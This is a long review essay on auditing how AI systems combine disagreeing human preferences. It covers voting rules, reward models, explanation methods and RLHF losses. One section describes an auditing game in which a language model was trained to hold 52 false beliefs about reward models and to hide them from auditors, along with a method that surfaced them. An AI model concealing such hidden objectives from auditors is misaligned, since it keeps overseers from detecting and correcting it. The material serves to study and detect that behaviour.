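| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With one forced choice from each anonymous annotator, all three cases produce the same data. Asking the same people twice identifies the second case, and letting people decline to choose identifies the third. Saravanan and colleagues proved that lasting disagreement, measured as the variance between people's average choices, is exactly twice the difference between the first two columns. This variance is 1 in the second case and 0 in the others.

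An uneven split is almost as ambiguous. In the five-person example, 60% prefer A to B. If that figure came from a large anonymous dataset, up to 80% of the annotators might have no preference. At that maximum, those annotators would split evenly when forced to choose, and the other 20% would all prefer A.

What a developer should do depends on why people's choices conflict. If people are wavering, it makes sense to average more labels. If they have a lasting disagreement, there is reason to personalise the answers. If they have no preference, the developer could ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three situations and found that a procedure given only anonymous choices picked the right remedy about as often as chance. Only a procedure that combined repeated questions with an option to decline reliably identified all three situations.

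The simulated data follow by design the theory's assumption that a person's two answers are independent apart from that person's underlying preferences. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make wavering look like lasting disagreement. An auditor could reduce this problem by waiting before asking again.

### When the losing answer was also acceptable

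Forced choices also hide cases in which people would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Malaysia, where people from different regions and communities may reasonably want different answers. For example, someone who asks when the country became independent might accept either 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

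Twenty participants judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of its three answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with a short reason. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one answer that most raters accepted.

This is good evidence that a losing answer is often acceptable, but weaker evidence that the answers reflect distinct cultural views. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each judgement had independently had that chance of being favourable, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are therefore better evidence of cultural differences than the 79% figure.

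Chua and colleagues also found that picking the most accepted answer made the first of the three look dominant. It won on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for the second and 14 for the third, although each had majority support on between 73 and 80 prompts. Much of this lead could come from ties, which are common with three judges. If the answers were equally popular and the first one listed won every tie, it would win on about 56 prompts on average.

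These results show that an auditor's wrong forecast does not necessarily mean the system's answer is harmful. If the system picks a different answer from the one the auditor predicted, the auditor has misjudged the rule, but the people affected may find both answers acceptable.

### Matching a rule's results without following it

An auditor might find a rule that matches most of a system's results. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) tested whether such a system also has the properties that the rule always has. They trained three types of small neural network to imitate three voting rules: Borda, Copeland and plurality, which picks the option with the most first choices. The training data were computer-generated elections with up to 77 voters and seven options.

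One such property is neutrality, which means that renaming the options changes only the name of the winner. The researchers randomly renamed the options in each election 50 times, and a network failed on that election if any renaming changed which option won. One network trained on plurality picked the right winners in 95.4% of elections but passed the neutrality test in only 80.5%.

Part of this gap exists because one inconsistent result in 50 is enough to fail the test. But if the network made errors independently 4.6% of the time, it would fail in about 90% of elections. It actually failed in 19.5%, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in a minority of elections, where the network's choice depended on irrelevant labels.

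Two of the three types of network also violated anonymity, because changing the order of the voters could change the winner. The third type could not violate it, because it averages the voters' rankings before processing them. None of the networks picked an option that every voter ranked below the same alternative. Hornischer and Terzopoulou then tried adding training elections that differed from existing ones only in the names of the voters or options. This did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity more than adding the same number of new elections.

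Auditors can use the renaming test without knowing what rule a system follows. If four friends get a different restaurant when the same preferences appear in a different order, the system is not following any fixed rule that treats the friends equally. Passing the test is less conclusive, because it depends on how hard the auditor searched for failures. An and Du describe this problem in learned auctions, where designers measure how much a bidder could gain by lying. A weak search for profitable lies can make an auction seem strategyproof when a stronger search would find violations.

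The rule a designer intended may also predict the results poorly. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite an experiment by Burka and colleagues in which a network learned from plurality elections with three options and seven voters. Its choices matched plurality 86% of the time and the Borda count 95% of the time. An auditor who relied on the designer's description would have predicted the network's choices less accurately than one who had studied them.

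But a rule that matches 95% of a system's decisions may still be the wrong one, because established rules often agree with each other. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's random elections, Borda and Copeland picked the same winners 85.7% of the time. The right rule might also be missing from the auditor's list. When the researchers trained networks only to satisfy desirable properties, without showing them any rule's results, the best network learned a new rule that agreed with the closest established one in about 91% of elections. An auditor who tested that established rule on random elections would probably accept it, and then mispredict about one election in eleven.

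### One model with several rankings

A rule can also fit badly because the system has more than one pattern of choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this on seven open models. The models repeatedly chose between pairs of items in four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options.

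Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has a single ranking and all its inconsistency is independent random noise, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this pattern more than such noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained significant when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

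The researchers then fitted a weighted mixture of up to five rankings. To test it, they hid every comparison between certain pairs of items and predicted those choices from the remaining comparisons. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest for the half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for the cities and jokes.

The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted a single ranking on the moral dilemmas and about three on jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the moral dilemmas fitted nearly five, but this estimate is less certain because, in simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well and was less accurate with five.

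Having several rankings probably doesn't fully explain the models' inconsistent choices. Gemma 3 12B's choices were also too inconsistent for a single ranking with independent noise, yet fitting a mixture to them yielded only one ranking in three of the four tasks. The paper acknowledges that noise affecting several items together could look like an extra ranking, and that no one has independently confirmed that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

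The same method found several rankings in human choices on the moral dilemmas. The ranking with the most weight, 59%, prioritized protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, prioritized protecting doctors and executives over them. An auditor who assumes that the data come from a mixture of consistent rankings can therefore find some evidence of the underlying groups in pooled comparisons.

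Forecasts of individual choices are less accurate when a model switches unpredictably between rankings. If it uses one ranking 70% of the time and another 30%, an auditor who knows both perfectly can still predict only 70% of the choices on which the rankings differ. It would be better to forecast how often the model will pick each option and check those shares over many runs.

### Comparing models with one another

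An auditor with no candidate rule can instead check whether one system behaves differently from others. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes such a method for detecting unannounced policies that a company has built into its model. The method requires a group of comparison models from different developers, but not a correct answer to each question.

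The auditor asks every model the same questions and measures how much the target's answers differ from the others' in two ways. The first is the average distance between the embedding of the target's answer and the embeddings of the other models' answers. The second uses a language model to score each answer for signs such as evasiveness or refusal, and compares the target's score with the median of the rest. The auditor then uses statistical tests to check whether the target differs more than the comparison models normally do.

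On 100 questions about sensitive topics in China, the version of DeepSeek-R1 on the company's own website differed significantly from the other models, but a version hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about US politics. Similarly, on 50 questions about Meta, the company's chatbot differed from the other models, but the open version of Llama 4, the model behind it, did not. A forecast about "DeepSeek-R1" could therefore fail because the auditor tested the model on one website and users reached it through another.

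In a controlled test, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. The measured difference grew as DeepSeek's share rose from 25% to 100%, which is good evidence that the method detects the intended kind of influence.

The results depend on the comparison models, most of which came from Western developers in this study. A group of Chinese models might have produced a different outcome. The auditor also checks for differences only on a topic they already suspect. If every developer trains on pooled comparisons in a similar way, their models could all under-serve the same minority, and comparing them would not reveal it. Comparison can show that one system handles a conflict unusually, but the auditor still needs a candidate rule to predict what it will do next.

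### A test that counts hits

Suppose an auditor has studied a language model's past recommendations for pairs of users and suspects that it picks the option with the highest product of the two ratings. The main rivals are the additive and least-misery rules, which served as witness rules in Du's audit. The auditor needs profiles on which all three rules disagree, like this one:

| Option | First user | Second user | Total | Lower rating | Product |
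|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| Q | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| R | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

The additive rule picks P, the product rule picks Q and least misery picks R. The test could then work as follows:

1. The auditor writes down the product rule, including how it breaks ties, and fixes the model version, the prompt and the website or service used to reach the model.
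2. The auditor creates 100 new profiles on which the three rules pick three different options, and shuffles the order of the users and options so that a habit of choosing the first one listed does not favour any rule.
3. The auditor records a forecast for every profile before running the model.
4. The auditor runs the model and counts how many choices match each rule.

Random guessing among the three options would get about 33 hits, and would get 42 or more only about 4% of the time. Besides comparing each rule with chance, the auditor needs to compare the rules with each other. If the product rule gets 45 hits and the additive rule gets 40, the auditor has learned little about which one the model follows. A result of 85 hits for the product rule, 10 for the additive rule and 5 for least misery would be much stronger evidence that the model follows the product rule.

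Even a perfect auditor might not get 100 hits, because a model can choose differently when given the same prompt again. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 20.4% of profiles when Du repeated the prompt. If it was always choosing between two options, the best fixed set of forecasts would have an expected score of at most 80% to 88%, depending on how the instability was spread across the profiles. The auditor should therefore run each profile several times and compare the hits with the best score possible given how consistent the model is.

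The choice of profiles can matter more than their number. Suppose a system always follows the Copeland rule and the auditor predicts the Borda winner. The auditor would be right about 86% of the time on random elections like Hornischer and Terzopoulou's, but never on elections where the two rules have different winners.

A successful test supports forecasts only for similar cases. GPT-5.6 Sol chose differently on invented and real ratings, so the auditor should repeat the test with real preferences and different kinds of options before claiming that the product rule predicts the model's choices in general.

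To test a reward model this way, an auditor needs sets of answers with known preference shares. In the five-person example, B should score higher than A if the model follows the Borda count, and lower if it follows the Copeland rule. An auditor could look for many sets where the rules disagree by having people compare every pair of answers, then check which order the model's scores follow. The people would have to resemble the original annotators, and the answers would have to be absent from the model's training data. If a forecast failed, the auditor would have to rule out a difference between the two groups of people and an error in how the model generalises before concluding that the model followed another rule.

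## Can a system explain how it combined people's preferences?

An auditor who can predict a system's choices may still not know the reasons for them. If the system is a language model, the simplest approach is to ask it to explain its choices.

### What models say about their own recommendations

When Waterschoot and colleagues had four small open models make recommendations for invented groups, they also asked each model to explain its procedure to someone who knew nothing about recommender systems. The members of each group had rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the explanations by searching for key terms, and an explanation could fall into several categories. A check by hand of 100 explanations largely agreed with the automatic sorting. The table shows how often each claim appeared with 25 items and with 75:

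| Model | Averaged the ratings | Popularity, undefined | Similarity between users | Diversity of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21% → 74% | 76% → 23% | 26% → 75% | 15% → 6% |
| Mistral | 67% → 78% | 25% → 22% | 1% → 1% | 11% → 64% |
| Gemma | 74% → 79% | 24% → 18% | 5% → 1% | 27% → 26% |
| Phi | 97% → 94% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 1% | 28% → 46% |

"Undefined popularity" means that the explanation called the items popular or well liked without giving any way to measure that.

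Most of the models' recommendations resembled those of the additive rule, which gives the same list as averaging the ratings because everyone had rated every item. But the models' explanations did not closely match their recommendations. With 25 items, Gemma's lists were closest to "most pleasure", yet 74% of its explanations mentioned averaging. Llama's lists matched the additive rule better than any other model's, at 0.92, but only 21% of its explanations mentioned averaging. With 75 items, 74% of them did, although averaging described its lists less accurately, with a match of 0.77. Random lists also score lower when there are more items, but even allowing for that, Llama's lists went from covering 76% of the distance between a random list and a perfect match to covering 61%.

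The claims about diversity are also odd. The items had numbers instead of names, and they had no descriptions, so the models had little basis for making a list varied.

Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models blended several procedures, which would explain why their lists matched the additive rule less closely as the number of items grew. Arithmetic mistakes could have had the same effect, since similar models make more of them as the number of ratings grows, even when they identify the right rule. The researchers did not change the ratings to test whether the lists would respond as the explanations implied.

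An auditor could quite easily test whether a model only averages people's ratings. Suppose four people rate an item 90, 10, 50 and 50, and the auditor changes all four ratings to 50. The average is the same, so a model that only averages should return the same list. If the list changes more often than it does when the auditor repeats the original prompt, something other than the average is affecting it.

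### Stronger models and partial explanations

No published study appears to have tested whether the stronger models of 2026 explain their group recommendations more accurately. Du asked three of them for a brief explanation when users delegated the choice, but analyzed the options they picked rather than the explanations. The models could apply both witness rules without error, so they should at least be able to describe a rule correctly.

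A system can accurately explain a choice without revealing why it used one standard rather than another. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, picked the additive winner for some pairs of users and the least-misery winner for others. It could accurately explain one recommendation by its high total and the next by its high lower rating, but neither explanation would show why the standard differed between pairs. A user who saw only one recommendation would not notice the switch. An auditor would have to collect explanations for many profiles and look for what predicts the change.

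The system that Waterschoot and colleagues built in 2026 uses a trained model to choose among six established rules, and it can at least record which rule it used. The reasons the model gives for its ratings are less reliable. DeepSeek wrote about six different justifications for each of the 890 human ratings in the training data. The model therefore learned to produce several plausible reasons for the same score, none of which came from the person who gave it.

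### Extracting criteria from preference data

A reward model produces a score without any explanation, so researchers look for readable criteria in the comparisons it learns from. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse a training method called constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers according to written principles. Their method starts with the judgements and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

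1. A language model examines each comparison and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each principle to the comparisons, and the method counts how often the principle favours the answer that people chose.
4. The principles with the best record form the final list.

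To test a list, the researchers gave it to a language model and asked the model to judge comparisons not used to create the list. One test used 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. The model already agreed with most of these judgements without any principles, so the researchers reversed all the labels to see whether the method could detect unfamiliar preferences. Agreement with the reversed labels was 34% without the principles and 61% with them. The method clearly detected the reversal, but reversing the model's unaided judgements would have produced about 66% agreement.

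*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few features from a longer list, to learn how two answers to the same prompt tend to differ. The network had 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much that feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance at predicting people's choices.

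Some annotators had written down their reasons, which the method did not use. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly selected inactive features. This is better evidence than predictive accuracy alone that the features reflect the annotators' reasons, although a language model judged the matches and people often describe their own reasons poorly.

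Both teams caution that a criterion can predict people's choices without having caused them. Findeis and colleagues add that several different lists may fit the same data equally well. But a reward model can learn a pattern whether or not annotators had it in mind, and Movva and colleagues tested this. In data from LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the requests were harmful. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no clear loss on other tests. This comes close to passing the explanation test, because changing the cited factor changed the result.

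Researchers can also look for features inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one feature that responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and another that responds to structured, analytical content.

### What the criteria leave out

These methods can explain which qualities a reward model learns to favour, but not how training settled disagreements between people. In their test, Findeis and colleagues took a majority vote among the four annotators before running the method, so the disagreement was no longer in the data.

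Keeping every label would not solve the problem. In the five-person example, suppose answer A is short, B and C are long, and B is more accurate than C. The extracted criteria might be that most people prefer the short answer and everyone prefers the more accurate long answer to the less accurate one. Those criteria would be correct whether the developer trained on all the comparisons, which puts B first, or on majority votes, which puts A first.

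If the data record who made each judgement, the same tools can at least locate disagreements. Movva and colleagues analysed one such dataset and found that the most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that always favoured lists would fail that minority, but its preference for lists would not reveal its aggregation rule, because the Borda count and a majority vote would both usually favour lists.

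Datasets also conflict with one another. Annotators of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, but LMArena's users did not. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits people's choices reward, found that people's choices favored politeness in two datasets but hardly did in a third, from chatbot arenas. When a developer merges such datasets, the number of comparisons in each can affect which preference prevails, and a list of criteria extracted from the merged data may show only that preference.

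### An auditing game with 52 planted beliefs

With real preference data, nobody has a complete list of the correct criteria to compare with the extracted ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The organisers trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes that include chocolate even where it is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide these beliefs. Teams of auditors tried to uncover its hidden objective, and some failed even after tens of hours.

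Kocher and colleagues developed a method that runs a model on ordinary text before and after such training and records which words the training made more likely to come next. On an open copy of the game's model, the words recorded most often were related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. They included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", the name of a programming language. Several versions of "AI" were also near the top, which pointed to the beliefs' common theme.

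A word identifies the subject of a belief but not the belief itself. "Kotlin" came from the belief that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code, but the word would fit just as well with a belief that they reward that feature. The auditor would have to follow up each word with experiments.

An aggregation rule would probably be harder to find this way. Each planted belief concerned a specific subject, so it left recognisable words. Using the Borda count instead of a majority vote changes the scores of contested answers on any subject, so there may be no such words to find. In a more relevant game, researchers would train several reward models on the same people's comparisons, combining the labels differently for each, and auditors would try to match each model to its rule.

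### Justifying an outcome from stated principles

Social choice theory offers a different kind of explanation. It starts from people's preferences and derives the outcome from principles they might accept. According to *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024), this research began with work by Cailloux and Endriss on the Borda count. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies the idea to committee elections.

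*Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) defines a justification as a set of principles and an explanation of how they force the outcome. The explanation must contain nothing unnecessary. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the principles, because contradictory principles could justify any outcome.

The five-person example, in which three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, allows a short justification for B. It uses principles that Peters, Procaccia and colleagues set out in *Explainable Voting* (2020):

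1. Imagine six more people. Two rank A over C over B, two rank C over B over A, and two rank B over A over C. Each answer comes first, second and third equally often, so these six people alone should produce a three-way tie.
2. Adding a completely tied group should not change the winner. The eleven people together should therefore have the same winner as the original five.
3. Among the eleven, two people who rank A over B over C are exact opposites of the two who rank C over B over A. The two who rank B over C over A are exact opposites of the two who rank A over C over B. These eight people cancel out, which leaves three.
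4. One of the three ranks A over B over C, and the other two rank B over A over C. The first person and one of the others would produce a tie between A and B. The last person prefers B, so B should win.

The steps that combine groups rely on reinforcement, the principle that if two separate groups share any winners, those options should win when the groups vote together.

Peters and colleagues proved that any Borda result can be justified in a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the number of options. The number of voters matters much less. Their explanation of a mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, was barely longer than one for eight voters. But ten times as many options can require about a hundred times as many steps, and they proved that these principles make this growth rate unavoidable for almost all sets of preferences. Such justifications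 therefore suit a shortlist better than a chatbot's unlimited range of possible answers.

A different principle, that a Condorcet winner must always win, justifies A in a single step, because a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. Boixel and Endriss proved that the same set of principles can never justify two different outcomes for the same preferences, but different sets can, as they do here. The Condorcet principle conflicts with reinforcement, so the group would have to decide which matters more. Boixel and Endriss suggest that a group could rank principles in advance and accept whichever outcome the best set justifies. Without that commitment, a company could search for principles that justify whatever its model did.

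A justification also does not show what caused the outcome. If a model picked B by tossing a coin, the four steps above would still be valid. They could help an auditor with an outcome check, but they would not pass the explanation test. By contrast, Peters and colleagues note that a record of the calculation lets voters verify that the system applied the rule correctly, but is unlikely to convince them that the decision was good.

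*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey of research on explaining collective decisions, reports that explanations based on such principles increased participants' satisfaction in user studies. That is a reason to offer these explanations, but people might be just as satisfied with a plausible but false one.

Justifications also depend on accurate information about what people want. Peters and colleagues discuss "virtual democracy", in which a system learns to predict each person's preferences and then applies a voting rule to the predictions. A pilot system for allocating food donations works this way, and the Habermas Machine's first vote is similar. A justification can cover the vote but not the predictions. If a prediction is wrong, every step of the justification can be valid and the outcome can still rest on a preference that the person does not hold.

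## Does writing the rule down make the aggregation easier to audit?

A valid justification for a system's result may have nothing to do with how the system reached it. If developers choose an aggregation rule in advance and have ordinary code apply it, the stated reason for the result is also its cause. Researchers disagree about whether developers should aim for this, and a written rule may govern only one step of the system.

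### The case for a stated rule

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* calls ordinary RLHF on data from diverse people a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". The paper argues that developers should decide deliberately whose preferences to override when people disagree, and that the result would probably be fairer and more widely accepted. It also argues that answers to factual questions would probably improve, because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important.

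A written rule helps auditors because anyone with the ballots can apply it again and compare the results. Auditors can also work out the rule's properties before anyone uses it. Suppose three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4 by reporting a 0. The median stays at 6 either way. Someone affected by the system can object to averaging on these grounds without knowing anything about neural networks.

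Publishing the rule also shows participants how to exploit it. The paper acknowledges that people may have less reason to misreport their preferences if they don't know the rule, but it warns that developers often can't guarantee that the rule will stay unknown, just as they can't guarantee computer security through obscurity.

The paper sketches several places to put a rule:

- **Before reward training.** A jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a fixed rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking.
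- **Inside the reward.** A model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and a fixed formula combines the predictions for a representative sample of people.
- **At the time of use.** The system writes many candidate answers to a user's prompt, predicts how a representative sample would rate them, and returns the winner under a fixed voting rule.

An auditor can recount a jury's real rankings, but only for the training prompts. Holding a vote at the time of use lets the auditor recount the choice of every answer, although the ballots are predictions.

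A list of written principles, as used in constitutional AI, does not replace a written aggregation rule, because someone still has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. The Anthropic researchers who developed the method described their selection of principles as "fairly ad-hoc". *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* suggests treating the principles as voters. A model would rate each answer by one principle at a time, and a further step would combine the ratings.

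### The case for learning the aggregation

*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023; Korean translation, *사회적가치도입을위한제안*) starts with questions that chatbots already face, such as whether to refuse to tell a racist joke. Future systems may have to help decide which research to pursue or which drugs are safe to approve. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed recording people as they deliberate about such questions and training a language model on the records, so that it can extend their reasoning to new questions. The model would learn from how the participants dealt with their disagreements, and nobody would write a formula for weighing one person against another.

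This approach can use information that a ballot leaves out. A ranking shows that someone put answer A last, but not that they would accept A if one sentence were cut. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* makes a similar criticism of online platforms where participants vote on short statements. These platforms can handle many people and map where they agree, but they have little capacity to process what people write and may miss the reasoning behind it.

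Supporters of learning can also point out that no written rule meets every reasonable condition. A learned rule might break those conditions less often on the preferences people really have. An and Du describe work by Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, who estimated how often rules for electing committees violate desirable conditions on realistic preferences. Established rules can violate them frequently, and researchers can train networks to violate them less often for a particular population. In other research, networks achieved higher total welfare than established voting rules. Researchers have also adjusted a network that imitated a standard rule so that people less often get a better result by not voting.

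These advantages are real, but the researchers judged the networks against explicit criteria, so the results support learning a rule only when the goal is stated. Leike's proposal is harder to audit because there is no calculation to repeat for a new question. An auditor would have to gather a new group of people, let them deliberate, and compare their conclusion with the model's.

### Losses that imitate voting rules

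Developers can change the voting rule by replacing the loss that trains the reward model, without redesigning the rest of RLHF. *Differential Voting* proposes one loss for the Kemeny rule and another for the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes.

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. In the five-person example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. The ranking A, B, C contradicts two people on A versus B and the same two on A versus C, which makes four contradictions. The ranking B, A, C has five, and B, C, A has six, so A comes first.

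A raw count of contradictions is useless for training, because small changes in the scores usually leave it unchanged and so give the optimiser no direction. The Soft Kemeny loss replaces the count with a smooth curve. If an annotator preferred answer a to answer b, and Δ is a's score minus b's, the loss for that comparison is

σ(−Δ/τ)

This is close to 0 when the scores clearly agree with the annotator and close to 1 when they clearly disagree. As τ shrinks, the curve approaches a step. The paper proves that the best-fitting scores then follow the Kemeny ranking, or the nearest ranking that the model can represent.

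But a steep curve makes those scores harder to find. With τ at 0.1, training pushes about 5,500 times harder on a pair with equal scores than on a pair whose scores are in the wrong order by one point. The Bradley-Terry loss instead pushes hardest on clear mistakes. A model that starts with a badly wrong order could therefore keep that order. The paper makes no claim about whether training reaches the best fit.

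The Soft Copeland loss for the same comparison is

−s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh(k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½))

The curve s levels off on both sides, so a large lead counts for little more than a moderate one. The constant k controls how quickly it levels off, and the λ term stops the scores from growing without limit. For a single pair, the paper proves that the answer with majority support gets the higher score. But with three or more answers, the same scores have to fit several pairs at once, so that proof no longer applies.

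In the five-person example, the strength of the penalty, λ, can change which answer comes first. If all pairs are equally common, k is 10 and τ is 1, the best-fitting scores put A first when λ is 1 but B first when λ is 5. A heavy penalty keeps the scores close together, in the range where s is almost a straight line, so the loss ranks answers by the Borda count. With a light penalty and a steep curve, the loss in effect counts contradictions, which is the Kemeny rule. The Kemeny and Copeland rules both select a Condorcet winner if there is one, but they can differ when there isn't. The paper's theorem about Copeland counting concerns how many rivals an answer outscores in the trained model, not how many majority votes it wins.

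An auditor who reads "Soft Copeland" in a system's documentation would also need the values of λ, k and τ. λ is meant to be small, but the paper describes common training practices, such as early stopping, that act as a similar penalty, so they might change the rule too.

The paper tested both losses on simulated preferences among five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each option. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when there were stable majorities, but was sensitive near ties. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry training did. These results show that the losses can work in an easy setting, where no language model had to generalise from one prompt to another.

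### Maximal lotteries

Some rules return probabilities instead of a single winner, which suits language models because they already choose their words partly at random. One such rule, the maximal lottery, starts from the majority margin M(y, z), the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if no other lottery q beats it on average:

sum over y and z of p(y) q(z) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every q

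In the five-person example, A has a margin of 0.2 over both B and C. Any lottery that sometimes chooses B or C therefore loses on average to always choosing A, so the maximal lottery chooses A with 100% probability.

In the three-way cycle described earlier, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The maximal lottery chooses each answer with probability 1/3 and ties with every alternative. If the lottery instead chose A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each, always choosing C would beat it by a margin of 1/12.

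The probabilities are less intuitive when the majorities differ in size. In the 23-voter example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment*, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets 64%, A 27% and C 9%. If one voter who ranks C first, B second and A third swaps A and B, A's probability falls to 23%. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but people may find it hard to accept that ranking A higher made A less likely to be chosen.

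Auditing a lottery also takes many runs. If the correct probability for B is 64%, a system that implements the lottery as specified could easily choose B anywhere from 54 to 73 times in 100 runs.

### How Nash learning approaches the lottery

Nash learning from human feedback has the best distortion guarantee of the methods discussed earlier. If training doesn't limit how far the language model can move from the starting model, the method's target is a maximal lottery. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The language model then writes answers, the preference model compares them with answers from the language model's current or earlier versions, and training makes the preferred answers more likely.

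The target is the mix of answers with the best result against its toughest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

In the three-way cycle, a model that mostly answers A makes C more rewarding, and a model that mostly answers C makes B more rewarding. Only an even mix of the three gives no answer an advantage. In practice, developers also penalise both sides for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues report that this modified game has exactly one equilibrium, which need not be the maximal lottery.

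Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested whether training produces the lottery. They prompted a small model, Gemma 2 2B, for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The simulated people had the same preferences as in the five-person example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. After ordinary RLHF, the model nearly always output red, the Borda winner. After self-play, it nearly always output blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, both models output blue. On the three-way cycle, the self-play model output each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model converged on green.

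In this test, the trained model matched the stated rule almost exactly. But it had to choose among only three one-word answers to a single prompt, so the result is weak evidence about long answers to unfamiliar prompts.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. The proof weakens the argument that every written rule must be seriously flawed, but hard choices remain, since A wins every time in the example even though two of the five people rank it last.

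Maximal lotteries can also be unstable. If 50.1% of people prefer B to A, B gets all the probability, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points moves all of it to A. Exact copies of an answer do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. Suppose B has all the probability, but 50.1% of people prefer a lightly edited version of A to B, and nobody minds which version of A they get. Adding the edited version reduces B's probability to zero.

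### Rules that protect smaller groups

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Each group g has its own reward r_g, and training looks for the model that will

maximise over π the minimum over groups g of the average r_g under π

Suppose the two groups in the five-person example give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Always answering B gives the majority one point and the minority two. Answering A one-third of the time and B two-thirds of the time gives each group 1.33 points, which is the highest score possible for the worse-off group. These scores would be the same if the groups made up 99% and 1% of the population.

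The rule requires rewards that can be compared between groups, and preference comparisons do not supply them. In the college example, mentioning the grant lowers the reward for high-income users by 1 unit and raises it for low-income users by 10. If leaving the grant out counts as zero for everyone, any mention pushes the high-income group below zero, so a system following the rule never mentions it. The scale from 0 to 1 used earlier keeps the same relative gains and losses but changes the zero point for high-income users, and the system then mentions the grant 9% of the time. An auditor who knows only that the developer "maximised the minimum" cannot tell which result to expect.

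Someone also has to define the groups. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that such methods generally assume the developer knows who belongs to which group. They propose a rule that needs only pooled comparisons. For each answer, the rule measures the share of people who prefer it to each rival, then takes the smallest of these shares. The share who rank the answer first cannot be higher than this, because those people prefer it to every rival. The rule then gives each answer a probability proportional to its smallest share.

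In the five-person example the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. They add up to 100%, so they are also the probabilities, and they match the true shares of first choices. The table compares this proportional rule with the others:

| Rule | Five people | Even three-way cycle | 23 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | Tie | C |
| Copeland | A | Tie | Tie |
| Kemeny | A | Tie | B |
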